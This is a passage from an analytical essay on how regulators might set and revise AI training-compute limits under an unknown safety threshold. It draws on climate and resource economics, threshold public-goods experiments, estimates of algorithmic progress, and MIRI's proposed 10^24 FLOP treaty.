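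Two regulators can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same safe runs. One believes there is a threshold somewhere below 10^30 and thinks each safe run brings developers closer to it. The other isn't sure that larger runs are dangerous at all, and each safe run makes her doubt it more. The safe runs can't settle which starting belief was better.

### A cake of unknown size

In 1976, the economist Murray Kemp posed an early version of this problem, in which someone lives off a cake and learns its size only when it runs out. Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, shows that the best rate of eating depends on the hazard, here the chance that the next slice is the last. If the hazard keeps rising as the cake shrinks, the eater should eventually eat more and more slowly. If it keeps falling, he should eventually eat faster. If it stays the same however much he has eaten,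 he should eat at a constant rate.

Suppose the hazard is constant and the resource is a carbon budget with an average size of 1,000 gigatonnes. If the benefit of emissions rises with their square root and the discount rate is 3% a year, the best rate is the discount rate times the average size, or 30 gigatonnes a year. The budget then lasts 33 years on average. If the average size were 2,000 gigatonnes, the best rate would double to 60 gigatonnes a year, so the budget would still last 33 years on average.

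In Kemp's cake-eating problem, the eater loses only further cake when the cake runs out, so he has no reason to stop early. Exceeding a carbon budget causes damage, but holding cumulative emissions at a level known to be safe means cutting net emissions to zero. A limit on each training run is much easier to maintain, because developers can keep training models at the largest size that has proved safe.

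### When to stay put

Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, study a case where staying at the current level brings a continuing benefit. Farmers and factories divert water from a river that also supports a species of fish. If the water falls below some level, the fish die out and society suffers a fixed loss.

If the manager knew the critical level, she would either stop just above it or, if the water was valuable enough, draw the river down past it. When she doesn't know it, there is a range of water levels at which she should do nothing. The bottom of that range is the level she would choose if there were no fish to protect. The top depends on the size of the loss and on how likely the next small drop is to cause it. If the river starts above this range, she should lower it to the top of the range and stop. If it starts within the range, raising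 the level would give up water without making the fish safer, and lowering it would risk more than it gained. For a large enough loss, she should never lower the level.

The running example gives the same kind of answer. With D at 3v, the expected-value rule set a limit of 10^25.5 FLOP. A regulator who starts below that level should raise the limit to it and stop. But developers have already reached 5 × 10^26, which is 2.7 factors of ten above 10^24. Raising the limit by another tenth of a factor of ten would add 0.1v in benefits, but it would also carry a 3% chance of crossing the threshold and losing 5.7v, an expected loss of 0.17v. Lowering the limit would give up benefits without removing any risk. The rule therefore holds the limit at 5 × 10^26, as it would for any D above 0.6v.

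The regulator is no more willing to accept hazard after surviving than she was before. She would still have refused to go past 10^25.5, and she accepts the present level only because somebody else took the risk and it turned out well. The best limit now depends on history as well as on the danger. Developers who expect a regulator to freeze the limit at the highest level reached therefore have a perverse incentive to train a very large model before she acts.

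Climate economists have found that an unknown threshold can justify increasing caution over time. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) simulate a policymaker who learns about a climate threshold from how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of crossing the threshold lowers optimal peak warming by up to 0.5 °C. Its effect on the optimal carbon tax grows over time, even though the policymaker rules out more low thresholds as the world warms safely past them.

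### Using the same tolerance again

Under a precautionary budget, by contrast, survival raises the limit sharply. With a tolerance of 10%, the limit in the running example was 10^24.6. Applying the same tolerance to the new range allows about 10^27, roughly 270 times the old limit and twice the size of Grok 4's run.

Suppose developers train at the new limit and nothing goes wrong. The regulator can remove another slice of the range and apply her 10% tolerance again. If she keeps doing this, the risks add up:

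| Times she uses the 10% tolerance | Limit in FLOP | Total chance of overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 19% |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 41% |
| 10 | 7.1 × 10^28 | 65% |

The chance of getting through five steps safely is 0.9^5, or 59%. After five steps, she has the same limit she would have set by accepting a 41% risk at the start, although she never knowingly accepted more than 10% at any step. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that limit in about two years.

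She could reply that past risks no longer matter once she knows the outcome. This is true, and it is why each step looks reasonable when she takes it. But she can make the same reply before every step, so she would never have a reason to stop under this rule. Under the expected-value rule she does stop, because the hazard and the amount at stake both rise with the limit.

One remedy is to apply the tolerance to the whole programme of increases. She could then take a single step to 10^27 and stay there, however many safe runs followed. Or she could plan five smaller steps with a tolerance of about 2.1% each, which also compounds to about 10%. Both plans end at the same limit. If harm always followed immediately, the smaller steps would give her more chances to stop in response to other evidence of danger. Under either plan, she has to avoid resetting the tolerance after each safe run.

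### Harm that arrives late

Harm may take years to appear, in which case a quiet period is weaker evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the point where rapid melting becomes unavoidable. They argue that most earlier models went to one of two extremes, assuming either that the catastrophe is certainly on its way or that survival proves nobody has triggered it.

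Their model allows for the cases in between. A catastrophe begins unseen when some total passes an unknown threshold, and it strikes after a random delay. The *legacy of the past* is the probability that people have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't struck yet. This probability falls with each year that the catastrophe doesn't strike, as long as the total doesn't rise further. A rapid recent increase leaves a larger legacy than the same increase long ago, because the catastrophe has had less time to appear.

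We can calculate the legacy for the running example. Suppose developers jumped straight to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a 45% chance that this was too much, and that any harm is equally likely to strike in each year that it remains pending. If nothing has happened since, the chance that they have already triggered the harm is:

| Average delay before harm | After 1 quiet year | After 5 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
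| 6 months | 10% | almost 0% |
| 2 years | 33% | 6% |
| 5 years | 40% | 23% |
| 20 years | 44% | 39% |

If harm takes 20 years to appear on average, one year without harm is almost no evidence of safety. Some harms from AI would probably appear quickly, such as an attack by an AI system that escapes control. Others might take much longer, for example if someone stole a model and used it years later to make a weapon. A record of safe runs should therefore reassure a regulator much more about the first kind of harm than the second.

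Delay also makes a precautionary budget ambiguous. With a 40% chance that the present level is already too high, a 10% tolerance would lower the limit to about 10^24.7. But a lower limit on new runs can't undo harm that an old run has already started. The regulator has to decide whether her tolerance applies to the total chance of overshoot or only to what a further increase would add.

### Fatalism and retreat

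A large legacy might seem an obvious reason for caution, but Liski and Salanié find that it can also be a reason for recklessness. In the case where the planner raises the total and then stops for good, she should stop when

b = k × [(1 − π) × h × A + π × a]

where

- b is the benefit of a small further increase;
- π is the legacy of the past;
- h is the hazard of that increase, if nobody has triggered the catastrophe yet;
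- A is the total loss if the catastrophe strikes;
- a is how much worse the increase would make a catastrophe that is already on its way;
- k is a discount for the delay, between 0 and 1.

If the legacy is zero, only the danger of triggering the catastrophe matters. If it is one, that danger no longer matters, and the planner considers only how much worse going further would make the outcome. When going further would not make it much worse, a larger legacy leads her to go further, because she may as well take the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism.

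When lower levels would greatly reduce the damage, a large legacy has the opposite effect. The planner should retreat at first, then return to the old level if the catastrophe doesn't come. In one simulation, a government faces an epidemic that might overwhelm the health system. Infections start at 230 people, and the government imposes a complete lockdown, which lasts longer when the legacy is larger. As years pass without a catastrophe, it relaxes the lockdown and infections climb back to 230. In another simulation, where the government cares more about output, infections start at 32 and rise steadily. They settle between 50 and 110, at a higher level when the initial legacy is larger.

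In their simplified model of a carbon budget, each extra tonne brings a fixed benefit now and adds a fixed amount to the damage if a catastrophe strikes. If the average delay is 20 years and the discount rate is 3%, the discount k is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.03), or 0.625. The fatalistic case then applies if a tonne's benefit is more than 62.5% of the added damage, and above some critical legacy the planner should never stop emitting. Now suppose the benefit is half the added damage, and past emissions already exceed the level at which she would have stopped experimenting. If the legacy is below 80%, she should hold the total steady. If it is above 80%, she should remove CO2 from the air for a while, then emit again until the total is back at its old peak, and stop there.

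This is a stylised model, and real governments can't remove and re-emit CO2 so freely, but the distinction is useful for compute. It implies that a regulator who suspects a past run was too large should first ask what could still limit the damage. If she can withdraw the AI model or restrict its use, the suspicion is a reason to do so quickly. If anyone can already download it, restricting it will achieve little. Even then, the fatalistic conclusion wouldn't automatically follow, because another large run could make the eventual harm worse or cause a separate one.

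People may also misread the evidence when harm does begin. In a model by Tankov (2025), the carbon budget is uncertain and measurements are too noisy to show clearly whether the climate has tipped. The best policy alternates between strong and weak periods as people's estimate of the danger rises and falls. Some policy reversals may therefore be a sensible response to noisy evidence, although they would make it hard to plan a power station or a data centre.

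Learning can also lead a manager into a collapse. In 2003, Garry Peterson, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock simulated a lake whose manager weighed the profits from pollution against the value of clear water. The manager compared rival models of the lake with the observations and chose the policy with the highest expected value. While the water stayed clear, the observations gave little information about the conditions that would turn it murky, and the more reassuring model gained support. The manager allowed more pollution until the lake collapsed, then cut it. After the lake recovered, the cycle began again.

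Unlike Tsur and Zemel's manager, the lake's manager didn't account for a threshold at some untested level. The lake could recover from a collapse, but if a harm can't be undone, a manager who finds the threshold by crossing it learns too late to prevent the harm.

### Targets that drift towards the threshold

A precautionary carbon budget grows as uncertainty shrinks, so better knowledge can lead to warming closer to the temperature the budget is meant to avoid. Lamboll and Rogelj (2026), in *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2 °C*, examine the common practice of interpreting "well below 2 °C" as a 66% to 90% chance of staying below 2 °C.

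Suppose forecasts of peak warming follow a bell curve. To have a 90% chance of staying below 2 °C, governments must aim for a median 1.28 standard deviations below 2 °C. With a standard deviation of 0.36 °C, that median is 1.54 °C. If research and observation halve the standard deviation, a median of 1.77 °C gives the same 90% chance. If the standard deviation falls to 0.05 °C, the median can be 1.94 °C. The chance of staying below 2 °C is 90% in all three cases, but 1.94 °C would not ordinarily be described as "well below 2 °C".

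Even without new discoveries in physics, the uncertainty shrinks as warming turns from a forecast into a measurement. Lamboll and Rogelj find that the drift has already begun. They used two simple climate models with the scientific knowledge behind the IPCC's assessments of 2013–14 and 2021–22. In one of these models, MAGICC, the median peak warming for each probability rose as follows:

| Chance of staying below 2 °C | Earlier assessment | Later assessment |
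|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.83 °C | 1.85 °C |
| 83% | 1.63 °C | 1.67 °C |
| 90% | 1.54 °C | 1.57 °C |

Lamboll and Rogelj propose translating the probability into a median temperature once, using what scientists knew when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and then keeping that temperature fixed. New science would still change how much CO2 the world could emit, but not the target. People widely read the weaker Cancún wording as a 66% chance, so "well below" must mean something stricter. Allowing for rounding, they arrive at a range of 1.65 to 1.8 °C.

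Whether the drift is a fault depends on why governments wanted the margin. If damage began abruptly at 2 °C and the margin were only protection against error, it would be sensible to move closer as the error shrank. But warming also does damage below 2 °C, and the wording governments agreed to suggests keeping some distance from it. Fixing the median has a weakness too, because the limit wouldn't tighten if scientists found that very high warming was more likely than they had thought but the median stayed the same.

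A rough equivalent for compute would be to keep the limit a fixed distance below the median safe total. In the running example, the initial 10% limit was 2.4 factors of ten below the median of 10^27. If the regulator kept that distance, each safe increase would raise the median by half as many factors of ten, and the limit would settle at 10^25.2, with a total risk of 20%. After safe runs up to 5 × 10^26, today's median is about 10^28.35. The rule would now set the limit at 10^25.95, which is below the level developers have already reached, so it gives the regulator no reason to go higher.

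### When a fixed target makes knowledge harmful

In 2011, Schmidt and colleagues described how a fixed probabilistic target can make information look harmful to a policymaker who expects to learn. Suppose the safe total for CO2 is 600 gigatonnes with probability 0.3 and 1,200 with probability 0.7. A government that accepts a one-third chance of overshoot may emit 1,200. If scientists offered to reveal the true figure first, the government would have to stop at 600 if that was the safe total, so its expected emissions would fall to 1,020. A government that cared only about emitting as much as the target allowed would decline the offer, even though knowing the figure would prevent any overshoot.

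The target can also become impossible to meet. If the government has emitted 700 gigatonnes when it learns that the safe total was 600, it can no longer keep its risk below one third. The rule then gives no guidance, although stopping at 700 would surely be better than continuing to 1,200. Schmidt and colleagues therefore suggest weighing the risk of exceeding the temperature limit against the cost of cutting emissions. Learning the safe total then has value, because it lets the government avoid overshoot when that total is low. But someone has to decide how much weight to give a particular risk, and targets were attractive partly because they avoided that decision.

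Fitzpatrick and Kelly estimated the welfare loss from such targets in 2017, using a model in which policymakers learn slowly from a noisy climate. A few warm years can push the estimated chance of missing the target above the tolerance, and policymakers must then respond immediately under the rule. A compute regulator who recalculated her limit after every new test result could have the same problem. She could avoid some of it by revising the limit only at set intervals or after large changes in the evidence, but she would then react late to a real warning.

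### When the safe total falls

The running example has so far held the safe total, S, fixed, but algorithmic progress lowers it for training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a safe run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP today shows only that a run of about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP will be safe next year, and one of about 5.6 × 10^25 the year after.

The margin provided by a lower limit therefore shrinks over time. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is 500 times smaller than Grok 4's training run. The table shows how long it would take, at several rates of progress, before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match what 5 × 10^26 achieves now. The last column shows the chance, in the running example, that a limit kept at 5 × 10^26 becomes too high within a year.

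| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the 500-fold margin is gone | Chance that a fixed limit of 5 × 10^26 becomes too high within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 14% |
| 6-fold | 3.5 years | 24% |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 54% |

The expected-value rule held the limit at the level already reached because staying there carried no risk. But as methods improve, a constant FLOP limit has the same effect as a rising one. To keep the effective limit constant, the regulator would have to cut the FLOP limit every year by the rate of progress. This would restrict developers less than it seems, since better methods would let them get the same abilities from smaller runs.

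### Why estimates of the rate differ

Published rates differ by a factor of 20, partly because they are based on different measures. The slowest is based on how well a model predicts text. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss, or prediction error, halved roughly every eight months, a little under a 3-fold reduction a year. This estimate includes improvements in pre-training but leaves out most of what developers do afterwards to make a model more useful.

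Estimates based on tests of ability tend to be higher, at around 6-fold, because test scores also reflect better data and post-training. These estimates depend on which tests the researchers choose, since methods have improved faster for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, than for many other skills. Some developers also train their models on material that resembles the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

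The highest rates are for catching up with earlier models. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate of about 60-fold compares the compute used for the first model to reach some level of ability with that used for much smaller models that match it later. Later developers can learn from published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. The first developer would have had neither advantage, so the rate for advancing the frontier is probably much lower.

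The rate at the frontier is the better guide if the regulator fears an ability that no model has yet. If a dangerous model already exists and she wants to stop others from copying it, she should use the rate for catching up. A strict limit could also slow progress, because researchers would have less compute to test new methods and fewer large models to learn from. The margins in the table might then last longer.

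### Revising a compute limit downwards

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global system for stopping training runs above a set size. They expect better methods to make any fixed limit outdated, so they suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limit, with legal powers to act quickly. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without the full approval of Parliament.

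A panel would still need a way to choose the new number. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't think tests of dangerous abilities can replace a compute limit, because nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has thought of. But they think a broad set of ability tests could show how far the limit should move. For example, if models needed 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain score last year and 2.5 × 10^25 this year, the panel could cut the limit to a quarter of its previous value. They add that such tests are still imprecise, so the limit would need a substantial safety margin.

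This method detects a better technique only after someone has trained a model with it and let others measure the result. Developers who keep their techniques secret could be well ahead of the panel's estimate. The panel would also have to assume that the compute needed for dangerous abilities falls at about the same rate as the compute needed for the abilities it tests.

The margin also has to cover the effective rise in the limit between revisions. At a rate of 3-fold a year, a limit that the panel revised annually would in effect triple between meetings. At 60-fold a year, it would rise 60-fold, and even with monthly revisions it would rise by about 40% between meetings.

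## When several parties share one limit

The rules so far assume that one decision-maker controls total use. With carbon, each government sets its own emissions, gets the full benefit of the energy it uses and bears only part of the damage. Countries may therefore exceed a limit that all of them think is right.

A shared limit that no one enforces can hold only if obeying it is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice.

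### Two countries and one safe total

Suppose two countries share a resource and both know that the safe total is 100 units. Each can use up to 100 units, and each unit is worth 1 to the country that uses it. If their combined use exceeds 100 units, each loses 80.

If each uses 50, neither has a reason to use more. Using one more unit would gain a country 1 but lose it 80, and even using all 100 would leave it with only 20. But if one country expects the other to use 100, restraint won't prevent the overshoot, so it should use 100 as well. There are two equilibria, and the countries need to settle on the better one. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*.

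Barrett (2013) explains in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* why a treaty is well suited to this task. When the threshold is certain and the loss is large enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe", because a country that broke the agreement would bring the disaster on itself.

Suppose the safe total is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150. The average is still 100, but each unit beyond 50 now raises the chance of overshoot by only one percentage point. That adds 0.8 to each country's expected loss, or 1.6 in total, which exceeds the gain of 1, so a single decision-maker would stop at 50. A country acting alone weighs that gain against only its own expected loss of 0.8, so it uses more.

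| Safe total | Both hold back | One holds back, the other uses 100 | Both use 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 50 each | −30 and 20 | 20 each |
| Between 50 and 150 | 25 each | −35 and 40 | 20 each |

The second row is a *prisoners' dilemma*. Each country does better by using 100 whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The loss from overshoot hasn't changed, but a country no longer suffers it all at once when it crosses a known limit.

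Restraint is still an equilibrium if the range of possible safe totals is narrow enough. If the safe total lies between 80 and 120, each extra unit adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of overshoot and gives its user an expected loss of 2, so both countries can stop at a total of 80. The threshold in this example is a range 80 units wide, where the expected loss from an extra unit equals the unit's value to its user.

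Barrett finds that uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. If the loss were equally likely to be 40 or 120, a risk-neutral country would still act on the average of 80. Fat tails in the distribution of the threshold also make little difference in his model. But if the expected loss is infinite, as in Weitzman's case, Barrett thinks every country should do all it can to reduce the danger, even if no other country does.

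### Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory games

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg first tested this reasoning with students in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They then looked for the dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Players in their games had to contribute enough to prevent a loss, much as countries have to make large enough emissions cuts.

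Each group had ten players. A player could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. With a threshold of 150, players ended up with €12.50 each if everyone contributed 15 chips, and lost €4 each if nobody contributed. Everyone also received €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody left owing money.

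The players first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding. Each player then made one real contribution, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg ran five versions with 500 students, using ten groups for each version. The average threshold was 150 in every version.

An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95, net of the €0.05 returned. When the threshold was uncertain, buying the chip reduced the buyer's expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range of possible thresholds. The theory therefore predicts that groups can cooperate if the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

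| Threshold | Expected saving from one more chip | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the 150th chip | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | none | 18% |

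With a threshold between 145 and 155, the other six groups had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss. With a threshold between 140 and 160, no group had any chance, because even the best contributed only 139 chips. So groups mostly coped with an uncertainty of 5 chips either side of 150, but not with one of 10.

The players seem to have understood that a wider range required more chips. Their average proposal rose from 152 chips when the threshold was certain to 166 when the range was widest, but their contributions fell by half. In a questionnaire afterwards, players in the groups with wide ranges said they had made proposals and pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

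The dividing line depends on the payoffs. If the loss had been €95 per player instead of €15, groups could in theory have cooperated even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. Parties that expect overshoot to be disastrous for themselves may therefore hold back under much wider uncertainty than these students did, though the experiment didn't test a loss that large.

Research on the safe total can also make cooperation possible, a benefit that a single decision-maker would not get. But this benefit may increase in jumps. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half but saved no groups, and only a further cut to 10 gave every group at least some chance. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a climate tipping point might narrow the range too little, or come too late for countries to act on them.

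Cooperation seems even harder when the probabilities are disputed. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the threshold was certain, and uncertainty hurt cooperation most when players also didn't know the probability distribution. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and shared the burden fairly. An uncertain threshold is still better than none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, because people cooperate more when they believe a dangerous threshold exists.

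### Requests from a pool of unknown size

Earlier experiments were about how much people take from a shared resource. In *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players* (Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman, 1990), groups played 30 separate rounds in which each member privately requested points from a common pool. Players received what they requested only if the group's total was no larger than the pool. The pool's size was drawn at random from a range the players knew, with every size equally likely.

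As the size became less certain, players overestimated it, requested more and expected the others to request more. Later researchers proposed several psychological explanations. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) mentions optimism, egoism and a tendency to assume that a more variable quantity is also larger on average.

Self-interest alone can also produce larger requests. *Equilibrium solutions for resource dilemmas* derives the Nash equilibrium for this kind of game. A larger request brings more points if it succeeds but makes success less likely. If n risk-neutral players balance the two, and the range is wide enough, each requests the largest possible pool divided by n + 1. For five players and an average pool of 500 points, this gives:

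| Pool size | Request per player | Total requested | Chance the pool covers it | Average total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 500 | 100 | 500 | 100% | 500 |
| 400 to 600 | 100 | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 250 to 750 | 125 | 625 | 25% | 156 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 167 | 833 | 17% | 139 |

Requests rise with the top of the range, so even players who know the exact odds ask for more as the range widens. A single owner facing a pool between 0 and 1,000 would request 500 and receive 250 on average, nearly twice what the five players receive together. *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* reports two experiments with groups of five that support the theory's main predictions. But players also overestimated the pool, which the equilibrium doesn't explain, so misjudgement probably played some part too. If so, correcting people's estimates would remove only part of the problem.

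### Where an unknown threshold supports caution

Some models predict that cooperation can survive. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, considers several parties who draw water from a reservoir that refills every year. If they take too much in one year, salt water gets in and ruins it permanently. Nobody knows how much they can safely take, but the present level of use has proved safe.

Diekert finds a cautious equilibrium, in which the parties stay at the present level of use if it is valuable enough. Otherwise, they increase their use once and then stay at the new level, provided the reservoir survives. The increase is usually larger than a single owner would choose. There is also always an aggressive equilibrium, in which everyone takes as much as possible at once.

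A version of the two-country example shows why parties sharing a limit can still have reason to be cautious. Suppose a total of 90 units a year has proved safe, each country uses 45, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 90 and 150. If one country takes one more unit, there is a 1-in-60 chance that both lose the reservoir. Its expected loss is therefore 0.75 units in every later year.

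The country keeps the whole extra unit in the first year. After that, both countries know that 91 units are safe and share them equally, so the country gains only half a unit a year while losing about 0.75. This net loss of about 0.25 a year outweighs the first year's gain of 1 if there are more than four later years. If the country could keep the whole extra unit every year, it would gain 1 and lose about 0.75 each year, so it would always take more.

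The main difference between the two results is how much of the gain from taking a risk is private. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, a player who holds back a chip keeps the entire saving, while all ten players share the risk. In Diekert's model, the parties share both the lasting gain and the lasting risk from going further, so only the first year's gain is private. Diekert's parties also start at a level they know is safe and can stay there, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players are heading for a loss unless they pay to avoid it.

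Patience therefore greatly reduces how much further several parties would expand than a single owner. In Diekert's worked example, if parties value each year's benefits 20% less than the previous year's, a single owner would stop expanding once 38% of the resource had proved safe. By his formula, ten parties would stop only at 64%. With a discount of 5% a year, the figures are 34% and 43%.

Diekert's result is theoretical, and he mentions an experiment by Bochet and colleagues in which people failed to settle on the cautious equilibrium, possibly because they couldn't communicate. The result also depends on the reservoir refilling. Diekert finds that when use depletes the resource, the threat of collapse can slow the parties down but can't generally get them to the best outcome. The model is therefore a poor fit for a carbon budget, because each year's emissions reduce what is left.

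### An agreed number as a focal point

In a coordination game, parties can use an agreed number as a *focal point*, a choice that each expects the others to make. When the threshold was exactly 150, 83% of Barrett and Dannenberg's players proposed that number. When the threshold was uncertain over the widest range, the most common proposal was 200, which would have guaranteed safety, but the groups contributed far less than that. A focal point helps parties who want to do what the others do, but it doesn't remove a reason to cheat.

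The parties can create that incentive themselves by agreeing on a limit and penalizing anyone who exceeds their share. In the two-country example with a safe total between 50 and 150, suppose the countries agree to use 25 each, for a total of 50. A country that breaks the agreement by using 100 gets 40 instead of 25, so a penalty of more than 15 makes it an equilibrium for both to comply. Breaking the agreement then brings a certain penalty at a known threshold, as exceeding the safe total did when that total was certain.

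The agreed total can help even if it differs from the true threshold and carries some risk. If the countries agreed on a total of 60 instead, they would have a 10% chance of overshoot and each would get 22 on average, slightly more than the 20 they get without an agreement. A penalty of more than 14 would be enough to enforce the agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which uses trade restrictions as this kind of penalty.

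Countries that share a carbon budget also have to divide it, and the German case showed that they have no agreed way to do so. A limit on the size of each training run avoids this step because the same limit applies to everyone. An inspector can also check one run without knowing how much compute the rest of the world has used. An annual world total for compute would need both an allocation and a running count of everyone's use.

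Developers still have an incentive to exceed a common limit on each run. In the running example with D at 3v, the expected-value limit was 10^25.5 FLOP. Suppose a developer gets all the benefits of its own run but bears only a tenth of the further loss from overshoot. Its preferred limit under the same formula is 10^26.85 FLOP, about 22 times higher.

Some compute numbers may already be becoming focal points. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes 10^26 FLOP as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. But parties that already use it as a trigger for examining runs wouldn't necessarily accept it as a cap.

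### Monitoring, repeated dealings and sanctions

The laboratory experiments may overstate how easily a real agreement would collapse, because students playing for a few euros are in a very different position from governments. The students couldn't inspect each other's contributions before making their own, punish anyone or return the next year. Governments can do all three to some extent.

Repeated dealings don't automatically solve the problem. Barrett argues that enforcement is generally weak even in a repeated game if countries can renegotiate. After a breach, the others may prefer a new deal to a punishment that also hurts them, and a country that expects this has little to fear from breaking the agreement. Diekert similarly doubts that parties would carry out a threat to empty the reservoir if anyone takes too much, although the threat could in theory produce the best outcome. Botelho,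 Dinar and Rapoport found that less uncertainty still helped players in a repeated game keep a resource going for longer.

Communication may matter more than repetition. In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, six players each had €40 and contributed over ten rounds. If the group contributed less than €120 in total, each player had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. All ten groups knew the target, but only five reached it. Barrett thinks this was mainly because players couldn't talk to each other.

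He also shows how a treaty could have made leaving unattractive. If all six players took part, each would contribute €20 and keep €20. If one left, the other five would do best to contribute only €84 in total. The player who left would then have to contribute the remaining €36 to prevent the loss, and would keep only €4. This works because the target is certain and the remaining members can credibly leave the rest of the contribution to that player.

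In some ways the experiments were easier than real negotiations. The players were identical, knew exactly what they could lose and, in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, agreed on the probabilities. Governments differ in wealth and in how much damage they expect, and they don't agree on how much compute is dangerous.

Compute may be easier to police than emissions in at least one respect, because very large training runs need many advanced chips, which only a few companies make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 largest AI companies. It suggests that developers notify governments before a large run, and that auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips to detect undeclared runs. Countries without certified regulation would lose access to advanced chips.

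Those measures would add the monitoring and penalties that the laboratory games left out. They would be stronger against countries that badly needed imported chips, and weaker if better training methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips.

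## How AI compute limits and capability thresholds have been set

MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is part of a complete draft treaty, with the inspections and penalties that the laboratory games lacked. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the text and explain their choices. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, whose rules would depend on the size of the run:

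- above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model;
- between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and must accept monitoring;
- below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

The middle band would work more like a licence than a reporting duty. Developers would have to submit their training code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the coalition's technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

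The ban would apply well below the present frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models. The technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for the number. Nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect models below 10^24 to be safe with current methods, and want some room for those methods to improve. They chose the lower figure so that hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident, since a cluster of 16 H100 chips needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe all these numbers as best guesses.

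Their method for setting the limit resembles the one behind planetary boundaries. They don't derive the limit from a probability distribution or quantify the benefits of larger models. But they reject a 10% chance of human extinction as wholly inconsistent with how people manage other risks, which implies a risk tolerance below 10%.

Other industries accept far less risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites a British nuclear standard that treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the running example, a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would put the limit only 0.14% above 10^24. The comparison is loose because the industrial figures, unlike the chance of overshoot, are rates.

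A 10% risk can be acceptable under an expected-value rule, and in Jones's model an even larger one is acceptable if AI also halves mortality. Someone who accepts his valuation and expects large medical benefits could therefore disagree with Scher and colleagues without disputing their estimate of the danger.

### Braking in fog

MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where "the correct decision is to slam on the brakes". This conclusion is less obvious for compute than for a car, because it depends on several premises that people can dispute separately.

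The running example assumes that some amount of training compute up to 10^30 FLOP would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator instead gives this a 10% chance, and otherwise thinks every run up to 10^30 FLOP is safe. The hazard at the bottom of the range then falls from one in 6 to one in 60 per factor of ten. The expected-value rule would permit nothing above 10^24 FLOP only if the loss D reached 60v, instead of 6v.

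**Nobody knows how far we are from the safe total.** This is the least controversial premise, but it doesn't favour slowing down by itself. Widening the range of possible safe totals can raise the limit set by an expected-value rule, as it did in the running example when the range was already wide.

**The loss outweighs the benefit of going on.** For someone confident that the cliff exists, the argument depends mostly on this premise, since the loss from human extinction plausibly outweighs the benefit of the whole range of compute.

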